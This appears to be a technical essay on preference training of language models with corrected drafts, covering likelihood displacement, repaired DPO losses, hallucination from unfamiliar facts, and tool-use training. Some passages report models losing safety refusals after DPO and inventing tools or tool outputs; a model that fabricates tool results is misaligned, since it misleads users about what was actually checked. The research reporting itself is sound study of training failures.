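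If the edit comes early in a long biography, there may be hundreds of these later terms and only a few for the city. Training could then reduce the loss by making the rest of the biography unlikely after "Boston", without making "Boston" any less likely.

### A lower loss and a less likely correction

Suppose that the natural log-probability of the corrected biography is −42 before training and that of the draft is −40. The model in training still matches the reference model, so the loss is 0.693. Training then changes the two values to −45 and −60. With $\beta = 0.1$, the new loss is

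$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1\,[(-45+42) - (-60+40)]\big) = -\log \sigma(1.7) \approx 0.168$$

The loss has fallen by about three-quarters, but the corrected biography is about 20 times less likely than before, since $e^3 \approx 20$. The loss fell because it measures only the gap between the two biographies' probabilities, and the draft's probability dropped much further.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that DPO's loss can reach its theoretical minimum when the rejected answer's probability falls to zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer's. The loss uses the logarithm of each probability, so it depends on proportional changes. A chosen answer with probability 0.4 can become at most 2.5 times as likely, while a rejected answer can become a million times less likely, and each further tenfold drop reduces the loss again.

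Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers even though training has reduced the loss.

A fall in the probability of one exact biography needn't matter. At a log-probability of −42, the chance of producing that text word for word was already below one in a billion billion. The effect depends on which other texts become more likely. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the probability shifts to answers as good as the chosen one, such as a paraphrase that also says Paris, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

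They could produce both kinds with one prompt and single-token answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, mostly in favour of variants such as "yes". When it was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that gained included "No" and "Never". These figures are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts. Displacement therefore does not require long answers or large datasets.

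### Why the two answers move together

If a model stored the probability of each answer separately, DPO would raise the chosen one and lower the rejected one. Real models use the same parameters for both. Let $a$ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and $b$ the same for the rejected answer. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $a - b$, which changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

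$$a \cdot (a - b) = \|a\|^2 - a \cdot b$$

The more closely the gradients align, the more that lowering the rejected answer's probability also pushes down the chosen answer's. If $a \cdot b$ exceeds $\|a\|^2$, the chosen answer becomes less likely. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured these products in *DPO-Shift* with Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs and found that 71.4% were positive. In most pairs, lowering the rejected answer's probability therefore pushed down the chosen answer's, though not always enough to make it fall overall.

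An invented example shows how DPO can raise another answer's score. Before choosing its next token, a model summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden state. Each token has its own vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector and the hidden state. Suppose the vectors for Boston, Paris and Vienna are (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2). If the hidden state is free to move, DPO shifts it in the direction of Paris's vector minus Boston's, which is (0, 1). Each unit of movement adds 0 to Boston's score, 1 to Paris's and 2 to Vienna's.

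| City | Before training | After one unit | After two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Vienna | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The gap between Paris and Boston widens throughout, so the DPO loss keeps falling. The probability of Paris rises at first, but then that increase shifts to Vienna, which appeared in neither answer, because Paris and Boston have so much in common that subtracting one from the other removes most of what makes Paris distinctive. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for single-token answers.

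Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, observed the early stage in a real model. One training step on a single pair made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. It also raised the likelihood of an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one. One step on a whole batch of pairs made many chosen answers less likely. The researchers attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between answers, which let an update for one pair affect another. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw a comparable pattern over longer DPO training, where the likelihoods of both answers did relatively well at first and then fell.

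### Edit distance or hidden states

Pal and colleagues, who proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive in 2024, blamed displacement on pairs with a small edit distance. That would make the Boston correction close to a worst case. Razin and colleagues instead measure similarity by the model's hidden states. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected answer. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

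$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The score has the same form as the gradient formula with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts more displacement. To derive it, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden states as if training could adjust each one directly. They also replace a set of coefficients, which they found to be mostly positive, with 1s. The score is therefore an approximation that needed testing.

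They tested it on UltraFeedback with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For each measure of similarity, they took five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from least to most similar, and trained a separate model on each. The CHES score perfectly ranked the groups by how far the likelihood of the chosen answers fell, with higher scores corresponding to larger drops. Edit distance predicted almost none of this, and the chosen answers became more likely in nearly all of its groups. A second dataset gave similar results.

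This is good evidence against edit distance as a general predictor, but it doesn't show whether edit distance matters for rewritten pairs. UltraFeedback pairs answers that different models wrote independently. Some of its closest pairs are close only because the answers are short, and in one that Yang and colleagues show, both answers are the word "Female." Pal and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers answers that differ in one token, as in the Boston example. Wu and colleagues' result with repaired programs also fits Pal and colleagues' concern, since plain DPO failed on pairs that shared a lot of code.

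Going by the formula alone, changing one word would give a score close to zero, because $H_w$ and $H_l$ are nearly equal. Two unrelated answers of similar length would usually have a negative score. If the reviser deletes a sentence, the draft has extra hidden states. These would push the score above zero, because Razin and colleagues found that over 99% of the products between hidden states from the two answers were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. By this measure, deleting the unsupported sentence about Yo-Yo Ma's first piece is riskier than changing Boston to Paris. Lengthening the answer would lower the score, but could teach the model to write longer answers.

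### When displacement undoes the training

Razin and colleagues showed the practical danger in safety training. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each unsafe prompt in a set twice, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model picked the better one. Training on these pairs with DPO reduced the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the model should have refused every prompt in the data. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%.

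Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a term that directly rewards the chosen answer's likelihood also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Filtering still worked with up to 15% of the pairs kept, but not with more.

The filter tends to remove pairs whose two answers are similar. Careful factual corrections produce such pairs by design, so a developer who makes them would lose much of their data. Changing the loss keeps more of the data.

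### Losses that protect the corrected answer

With $r_w = \beta g_\theta(x,y_w)$ and $r_l = \beta g_\theta(x,y_l)$, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. In the displaced example, $r_w$ is −0.3 and $r_l$ is −2.

The simplest repair adds the negative log-likelihood of the corrected answer:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The added term directly penalizes any fall in the corrected answer's probability, but its weight $\alpha$ is hard to choose. Cho and colleagues show that the chosen answer's gradient has a weight of $\beta\sigma(r_l - r_w) + \alpha$. With the common values $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the added term contributes at least ten times as much as DPO, and its share grows as DPO's weight shrinks. Training then comes close to ordinary imitation of the reviser, including its style. In a two-answer illustration, they found that $\alpha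 = 0.1$ did not fix DPO's problem and $\alpha = 10$ moved the model far from its starting point.

Berger and colleagues' translation experiments show that training a model to imitate corrections helps most when the model is unlikely to produce them itself. Their multilingual model often translated its own instructions into Russian instead of the source text, so it was unlikely to produce either the machine translation or the correction. On an automatic quality scale from 0 to 100, it scored 65.1 in Russian before training and 72.9 after identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. Adding a likelihood term, which trains the model to imitate the correction, raised the score to 93.7. Fine-tuning on the corrections before using the combined loss raised it to 94.8. In German, which the model already translated well, all these methods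 scored between 97.2 and 97.6. Fine-tuning on the corrections alone reached 93.6 in Russian and 97.0 in German, so the rejected drafts added only about a point at most.

DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda \max(0, -r_w)\big)$$

Cho and colleagues object that lowering the draft further can still compensate for the penalty. With $\lambda = 5$, the displaced example has a loss of 0.598. If the draft's log-probability falls from −60 to −80 while the correction stays at −45, the loss drops to 0.105. (The title of *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) refers to a different loss, which penalises the reference model's most likely answer and shares the abbreviation DPOP.)

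DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, weakens the push against the rejected answer by multiplying its term by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(r_w - f\,r_l)$$

When the gradients align, this makes the chosen answer more likely than the same step of DPO would. But it usually leaves a smaller gap between the two answers, so Yang and colleagues recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. DPO-Shift did better than DPO in their tests on ordinary preference datasets, but they didn't use corrected drafts.

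APO-zero gives each answer its own target instead of scoring only the gap:

$$\ell = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with equal weight. In APO-zero, the weight for each answer is largest when the answer's probability is unchanged and shrinks as that probability moves in either direction. In the displaced example, the weights are 0.244 for the correction and 0.105 for the draft, so the upward push is more than twice as strong as the downward push. This probably explains some of APO-zero's advantage on the CLAIR pairs. Even so, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that the trained models still gave a higher absolute probability to the drafts than to GPT-4-turbo's revisions.

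A companion loss, APO-down, lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers that of the rejected one more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend it when the model already writes better answers than the chosen ones. On the CLAIR pairs, where the revisions were better than Llama's drafts, it reduced the score by 5.22 points on average.

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO, which limits how much suppressing the draft can lower the loss. It replaces $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ in the rejected term with the mixture $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, which can't fall to zero. For a single pair, if every update lowers the loss, the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability.

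The table applies each loss to the example in which the correction falls from −42 to −45 and the draft from −40 to −60. The settings are illustrative.

| Loss | Before training | After displacement |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.168 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, α = 0.1 | 4.893 | 4.668 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, α = 1 | 42.693 | 45.168 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.598 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | 0.693 | 0.263 |
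| APO-zero | 0 | −0.306 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.815 |

Values can't be compared across rows, but the direction of change within a row is meaningful. Only the stronger likelihood term and Bounded DPO give the displaced model a higher loss than the starting model. The other losses may still steer training away from displacement, but at these settings they give the displaced model a lower loss.

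### Mask-DPO: leaving out the wrong sentences

A verifier that has checked every claim knows more than which answer is better, and the loss can use that information. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, train only on the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the wrong sentences of the rejected one. Let $T_w$ be the set of correct sentences in $y_w$, $F_l$ the set of wrong sentences in $y_l$, and $g_i$ the part of $g_\theta$ that comes from sentence $i$. The loss is

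$$\ell_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{i \in T_w} g_i - \sum_{j \in F_l} g_j\Big]\Big)$$

Gu and colleagues sampled several answers to each of about 8,000 questions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A fact-checking model, ANAH-v2, labelled every sentence, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences formed a ranked pair. On 177 questions about unseen topics, the share of correct sentences was 49.2% before training, 68.4% after plain DPO and 77.5% with the mask. ANAH-v2 supplied both the training labels and these scores. On FActScore, used as a separate check, the benefit from the mask was smaller, from 23.4% to 25.6%.

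On biographies, the model's FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2. The score rose because the model left out a larger share of its false facts than of its correct ones.

The source of the chosen answers also made a large difference. In one variant, Llama wrote the chosen answers with a reference document in its prompt and the rejected answers without one. The trained model scored 39.4% on the main test, about ten points lower than with no training. One possible reason is that the documents supplied facts the model didn't know. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, saw a gain from biographies written with retrieved documents.

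Gu and colleagues didn't test rewritten pairs, but the mask would change the earlier derivation. Correct sentences that the draft and the correction share would count only on the chosen side, so they would no longer cancel, and training would directly raise their probability. The mask would also stop DPO from lowering the probability of correct sentences that follow an error. It is still coarse for small edits, because it would treat "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist who was born in Boston in 1955" as one wrong sentence, although it contains two correct facts. Wu and colleagues' loss for repaired programs works on changed lines, and a factual version could mask everything except the words that the reviser replaced.

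### Chains of revised spans

A developer can also break a large revision into a series of small ones. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues asked people to mark passages they disliked in 277 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to say why. Llama then rewrote the passages one at a time, from left to right. Each version and the next formed a preference pair, giving 1,303 pairs. Because Llama revised its own answers, the chosen texts had no other model's style.

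The researchers compared these pairs with several alternatives. The table shows Elo ratings from human judges, where a higher rating means a model wins more comparisons.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 |
| Two sampled answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 |
| Original and version with the first passage fixed | 277 | 1525 |
| Original and final version | 277 | 1612 |
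| Adjacent versions, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Adjacent versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

Revision did much better than ranking. Splitting the revision into steps added only a 22-point lead over full rewrites, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and isn't statistically significant. With equal numbers of pairs, the lead shrinks to 8 points. The judges made only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, too few to detect a modest benefit from smaller edits.

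The choice of loss mattered here too. DPO on adjacent versions could make the model degenerate, and CH-Wang and colleagues chose the loss for each kind of pair by its results on separate validation data. APO-down worked best for every kind of revision, whereas D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had found APO-zero far better for theirs. This may be because CH-Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on the final versions. The intermediate versions may then have been worse than what the model could already write, and APO-down is meant for that case.

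A fact-checking tool could replace the annotators by marking each refuted claim for rewriting. That would produce one pair for Boston and another for the unsupported story about the first piece. CH-Wang and colleagues warn that intermediate versions can be inconsistent. For example, a biography would be inconsistent if the reviser had corrected the birthplace but not yet the Massachusetts childhood that followed from the original one. A reviser would need to group such claims and correct them together.

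## Corrections that contain facts the model does not know

Even a one-word correction may contain a fact the model doesn't know. Yo-Yo Ma is famous, so a model that wrote that he was born in Boston has probably also read that he was born in Paris, and training can make it more likely to use what it read. But a draft might instead say that Marta Lind, a hypothetical cellist who appears only in one concert archive, was born in 1953, and the reviser might check the archive and change the year to 1949. The resulting preference pair is accurate, but the model in training can't work out the year from her name.

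### Evidence that only the reviser sees

Let $e$ be the evidence a search returns. The reviser writes the corrected answer $y$ with both the prompt $x$ and the evidence in view, so its text follows a distribution $p(y \mid x, e)$. The model in training has to produce the same text from $x$ alone. Under plain imitation, which minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the best it can do is average the reviser's distributions over the evidence that might have turned up:

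$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \sum_e p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, e)$$

Even this ideal model has a higher loss than the reviser. The difference is the mutual information $I(y; e \mid x)$, which measures how much the evidence adds to what the prompt reveals about the answer.

A large model could memorise Lind's birth year after enough passes over the data. The average matters when the model can't tell one obscure musician from another. Suppose the training set has thousands of them, with birth years spread evenly over 50 years. Without memorising individual people, the model can do no better than give each year a probability of 2%. It will then name the wrong year 98% of the time, and it will do so without hedging because every training answer stated a year that way.

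The argument carries over to DPO only in part. Suppose again that the model can't tell the prompts apart, and that the years in the drafts and corrections are independent of each other. Let $q_w(y)$ be the share of corrections that give year $y$, and $q_l(y)$ the share of drafts that do. The Bradley-Terry model fits such pairs exactly when the reward is $\log(q_w/q_l)$ plus a constant, which makes the best model under DPO

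$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{q_w(y)}{q_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the drafts follow $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ is 1, this is $q_w$, the same average that imitation gives. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so a year that is twice as common in the corrections as in the drafts has its weight multiplied by 1,024. Training usually stops well short of this optimum, but the formula suggests that DPO can exaggerate whatever differences exist between the corrections and the drafts.

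In the Lind pair, the words before the year are the same in both answers, so they cancel in the DPO loss and the model isn't directly trained to name a year. If the draft had said "in the middle of the century", the pair would reward precision, and the model could learn to be precise about people it knows nothing about. Fine-tuning on the corrected answers before DPO, or adding a strong likelihood term to the loss, brings back the problem with imitation.

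### Fine-tuning on new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when a model learns unknown facts by imitation. They sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them, then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it knew before fine-tuning.

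PaLM 2-S learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best score on separate development questions, after 5 to 10 passes, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned the whole training set and answered the test questions less accurately. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear fit,

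$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

where $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples the model had learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The fit explained 86% of the variance. Learning an unknown fact cost slightly more accuracy than learning a known one gained.

Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on facts the model had known well. When trained only on unknown facts, PaLM 2-S answered 95.6% of its best-known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Errors also rose on kinds of questions that were absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned, in general, to give answers it had no basis for.

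Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) replicated the effect but dispute that explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. The larger models showed the same pattern.

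To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught models invented facts about places with either realistic names or random identifiers. After learning that the fictional "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them. If the models had been learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of facts should have done similar harm, so they attribute the forgetting to interference between facts with similar representations. If they are right, teaching a model Lind's birth year could disturb what it knows about other cellists.

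They also reduced the forgetting. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy, then trained it on all the facts with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. The drop in accuracy on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Updating only the attention layers also protected old knowledge, but it did so by preventing the model from learning new facts (it got 1% of them right).

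DPO's frozen reference model may give some of the same protection. Neither study tested this, and Gekhman and colleagues left preference training to future work.

### Guesses that copy the training answers

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (a different Kang from EVER's), looked at what a model says when it doesn't know the answer. They proposed that training teaches it a single "blind guess" for all unfamiliar prompts:

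$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for prompt $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. When the model learns by imitation, the blind guess is the mix of answers in those examples, as with the 50 birth years.

In one test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the correct answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. When the unfamiliar training questions used all four letters, the predictions moved towards an even split across all four.

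The same thing happened under reinforcement learning. The model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, it guessed when declining to answer also lost 3 points, but declined when declining scored 0. With a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ points on average, so if declining scores 0, the model should answer only when $p$ is above 60%.

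Reward models can also learn to guess blindly. When all the unfamiliar answers in its training data were correct, a reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones. Rewritten pairs carry a related risk, because they put true but unfamiliar claims on the chosen side. Kang, Wallace and colleagues compared two reward models for biographies, one trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and the other on answers from Llama-2-7B, the model being trained. Reinforcement learning raised the share of true facts from 47% to 53% with the first reward model and to 64% with the second. They attribute the difference to Llama's own errors on unfamiliar subjects, which taught the second reward model to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

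### Training on biographies written with retrieval

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test of the mismatch for preference pairs. The researchers had Llama-2-7B write biographies of 500 people with and without retrieved documents, trained it on the results, and tested it without documents on 183 other people.

| Training | FActScore | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
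| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with documents at test time | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents preferred to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training the model to imitate the more accurate biographies made it slightly less accurate, and training it to prefer them with DPO made it much less accurate. The model had written about 34 claims per person when it had documents. After DPO, it wrote about 48 without documents, and nearly three-quarters of those were wrong. DPO seems to have taught the model to write even more detail than the chosen biographies contained, without giving it the knowledge to support that detail.

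Kang and colleagues saw the opposite with EVER, where DPO on biographies written with retrieval raised the score by about 13 points. Both teams used DPO, so the choice of loss can't explain the conflict. EVER's correction step, which may have left safer claims in its chosen answers, can't explain this gain either, because the gain came from uncorrected biographies.

The metric could explain more of the gain. Kang and colleagues reported only FActScore, whereas Lin and colleagues counted correct and wrong facts. In their tests, Llama-2-70B-chat wrote 23.4 correct and 43.6 wrong facts per biography, compared with 15.3 and 13.5 for the pretrained 70B model prompted with examples. If EVER's smaller chat model behaved similarly, it had many wrong claims to cut. Training that made it write less could therefore raise its score even if it learned nothing new.

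A difference between chat and pretrained models can't fully explain the results, though. Gu and colleagues also used a chat model, and it lost about ten points when the chosen answers were written with a reference document. Two of the three comparisons show harm, and EVER, the exception, gives the least detail about what its trained models wrote. Counting the correct and wrong facts in EVER's biographies would help a lot to settle the question.

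None of these experiments used a draft paired with its own minimal correction. Such a pair contains far fewer unfamiliar facts than a whole biography written from documents, so the harm may be smaller.

### Testing whether the model knows a fact

A developer can avoid much of this risk by checking whether the model knows each replacement fact. For Lind, the developer would turn the correction into a question, "In what year was the cellist Marta Lind born?", and ask the model without giving it any tools. Gekhman and colleagues check by repeated sampling. They use ten prompts, each with four different example questions and answers. For each prompt, they collect the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers. They then sort the fact into one of four categories.

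| Category | Ten most likely answers | 160 random samples | Share of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | Some right | 17% |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% |

The Unknown label was reliable. Even after training on other facts, PaLM 2-S answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. The label also separated known from unknown facts better than asking the model how likely the correct answer was to be true.

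WeaklyKnown is harder to interpret, because some of those right answers may be lucky guesses. A model that guesses evenly among 50 years has a 96% chance of naming the right one at least once in 160 tries. For birth years, it would be better to require that the right year appear clearly more often than the others. Long training on WeaklyKnown facts also reduced overall test accuracy, from 39.2% to 35.4%.

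The number of samples matters too. If eight independent samples are all wrong, the model's true chance of being right could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. With 160 samples, the limit is 1.9%. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 samples per maths problem, which lowers the limit to about 0.3%. Checking all 30 claims in a biography with Gekhman and colleagues' method would take 5,100 short answers, but a developer making rewritten pairs needs to check only the facts that the reviser added or changed.

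In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, a model trained only on MaybeKnown facts reached the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts and 37.5% for Unknown ones. This somewhat weakens the case for rewriting, because the facts that only a reviser can supply are also the riskiest to train on.

### Writing the chosen answer when the fact is unknown

If the model sometimes gives 1949 as Lind's birth year, the reviser can safely put that year in the chosen answer. If it never does, replacing 1953 with 1949 is an attempt to teach the model a new fact. That may be worth doing for facts such as a company's own product names, with a safeguard like the one Kaplan and colleagues used, but it probably isn't for thousands of obscure birth years.

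The simplest alternative is to delete the year. The chosen answer then contains no unfamiliar fact, and the pair teaches the model to leave such details out, which makes its answers somewhat less specific.

The reviser can also express doubt. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, replacing the answers for those facts with "I don't know". The trained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. When trained on the original labels, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. With the new labels, training for longer stopped reducing accuracy on the questions the model answered.

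Training examples should express doubt on questions that are unfamiliar to the model. Kang, Wallace and colleagues trained one model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions and another to say it equally often to questions picked at random. The first declined more often as questions became less familiar, while the second declined at about the same rate whether or not it knew the answer. A reviser that adds a disclaimer whenever a search fails could produce the second kind of model, because searches also fail on things the model knows well.

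Whichever option the reviser chooses, it probably shouldn't repeat the error to correct it. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied false statements that models make while reasoning to a right answer. Reinforcement learning usually bases the reward on the final answer but applies it to the whole text, including any false statements.

Researchers trained six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families and used GPT-4.1-mini to pick out false statements from rewarded texts. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one option. The memorisation score is the average rate at which later versions of the model picked the false statement, minus the rate just before training on it. The score averaged 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for false statements about questions left out of training.

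Retracting the statement made almost no difference. On trivia questions, the average score was about 3.8 points for falsehoods the model later retracted and 3.9 for the rest. After training on a falsehood, the models became 7.23 points less likely to choose "none of the above" when it was an option. A mild penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced memorisation by only about half a point.

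Atmakuru and Goyal note that a multiple-choice test doesn't show that a model would state the falsehood in an ordinary answer, but the falsehoods also became more probable as free text after training. Though Atmakuru and Goyal didn't test DPO or rewritten pairs, a chosen answer such as "She was born in 1949, not 1953" would repeat the wrong year from the rejected answer, so DPO would discourage that year less than if the reviser had deleted it.

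### Keeping the search in the answer

The mismatch disappears if the chosen answer includes the search. It would contain a query for Marta Lind's birth year, the passage from the archive and then the answer, 1949. The model then generates the year with the evidence already in its context. All the model needs to learn from the prompt alone is when to search and what to search for.

The loss should leave out the archive's text, which comes from the tool, because training on it would teach the model to write search results itself. A citation without a search would also bring back the mismatch, because the model would have to produce the source from memory.

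Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs much like these, in which the chosen answer used a tool and was right, and the rejected one used no tool and was wrong. The tools were a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine and a translator. The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of right answers, some with tools and some without. The table shows accuracy on rare facts (PopQA), two sets of more general questions, and maths problems.

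| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PopQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 31.6% | 77.5% | 41.1% | 63.2% |
| Tools, no training | 33.1% | 75.0% | 38.3% | 58.4% |
| Tools, DPO on the pairs | 33.5% | 73.9% | 37.8% | 57.1% |
| Tools, fine-tuned on the mixture | 35.3% | 78.9% | 40.6% | 61.3% |

Tools helped most with rare facts, where the model's memory is weakest. DPO added almost nothing on these facts and slightly lowered the other scores. Mixing in answers without tools worked better, perhaps because the model learned when a search wasn't needed. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned only on answers that used tools. The model then called a tool on 75.2% of maths problems, up from 7.2%, and its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%.

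Stronger models overuse tools too. Zeng and colleagues gave models tools for easy school maths problems, which each model could solve at least half the time without them. Gemini 3's accuracy on these problems fell from 98.0% to 86.5%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 99.3% to 95.0%. If the researchers selected the problems using the same runs that provide the scores without tools, lucky runs would inflate those scores and exaggerate the drops. On hard problems, tools raised Gemini 3's accuracy from 11.9% to 62.9%, though selection may exaggerate that gain too.

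Zeng and colleagues found no consistent link between how often a model could solve a problem unaided and how often it called a tool. They attribute this partly to training that rewards only the final answer and so doesn't penalise unnecessary calls. To reduce these calls, they used DPO on pairs that favour correct answers with few calls over correct answers with many. This cut a 32-billion-parameter model's tool use by 82.8% and raised accuracy by 3%. A developer making factual pairs could apply the same idea by keeping the search in the chosen answer only when repeated sampling shows that the model doesn't know the fact.

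Training on tool calls can also make a model invent them. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that require a particular tool, such as the current time in a named village, without giving them that tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning on tool use with written reasoning, the rate rose to 90.2%, although the model had become better at using real tools. Training without the written reasoning raised the rate only to 41.4%.

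Newer models did much better when no tools were available. Qwen3-8B invented a tool in 4.1% of cases, or 5.4% with its reasoning mode on. When an irrelevant tool was available, however, it failed in 36.2% of cases with reasoning off and 56.8% with it on. A training set with visible searches should therefore include prompts for which no suitable tool exists and the chosen answer states this. Yin and colleagues found that using DPO to reduce invented calls also made the model substantially less useful, so adding these prompts may have the same drawback.

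## Errors made by the tool and by the model that reads it

So far, the Marta Lind example has assumed that the archive has her correct birth year and that the verifier reads it correctly. If either is wrong, the reviser may replace a true year with a false one, and the preference pair then trains the model towards the error.

### Where a false correction comes from

Suppose Lind really was born in 1949. A correction can go wrong in several places.

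| Source of the error | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wrong source | The draft says 1949, but the archive misprints the year as 1953. |
| Outdated source | The draft names Lind's current orchestra, but the page names the one she left. |
| Failed retrieval | The search returns a page about another Marta Lind, born in 1971. |
| Misread evidence | The page says that Lind first performed in 1967, and the verifier takes this as her birth year. |
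| Bad rewrite | The draft says 1953 and the verifier rightly flags it. The reviser changes the year to 1949 but adds a false birthplace. |

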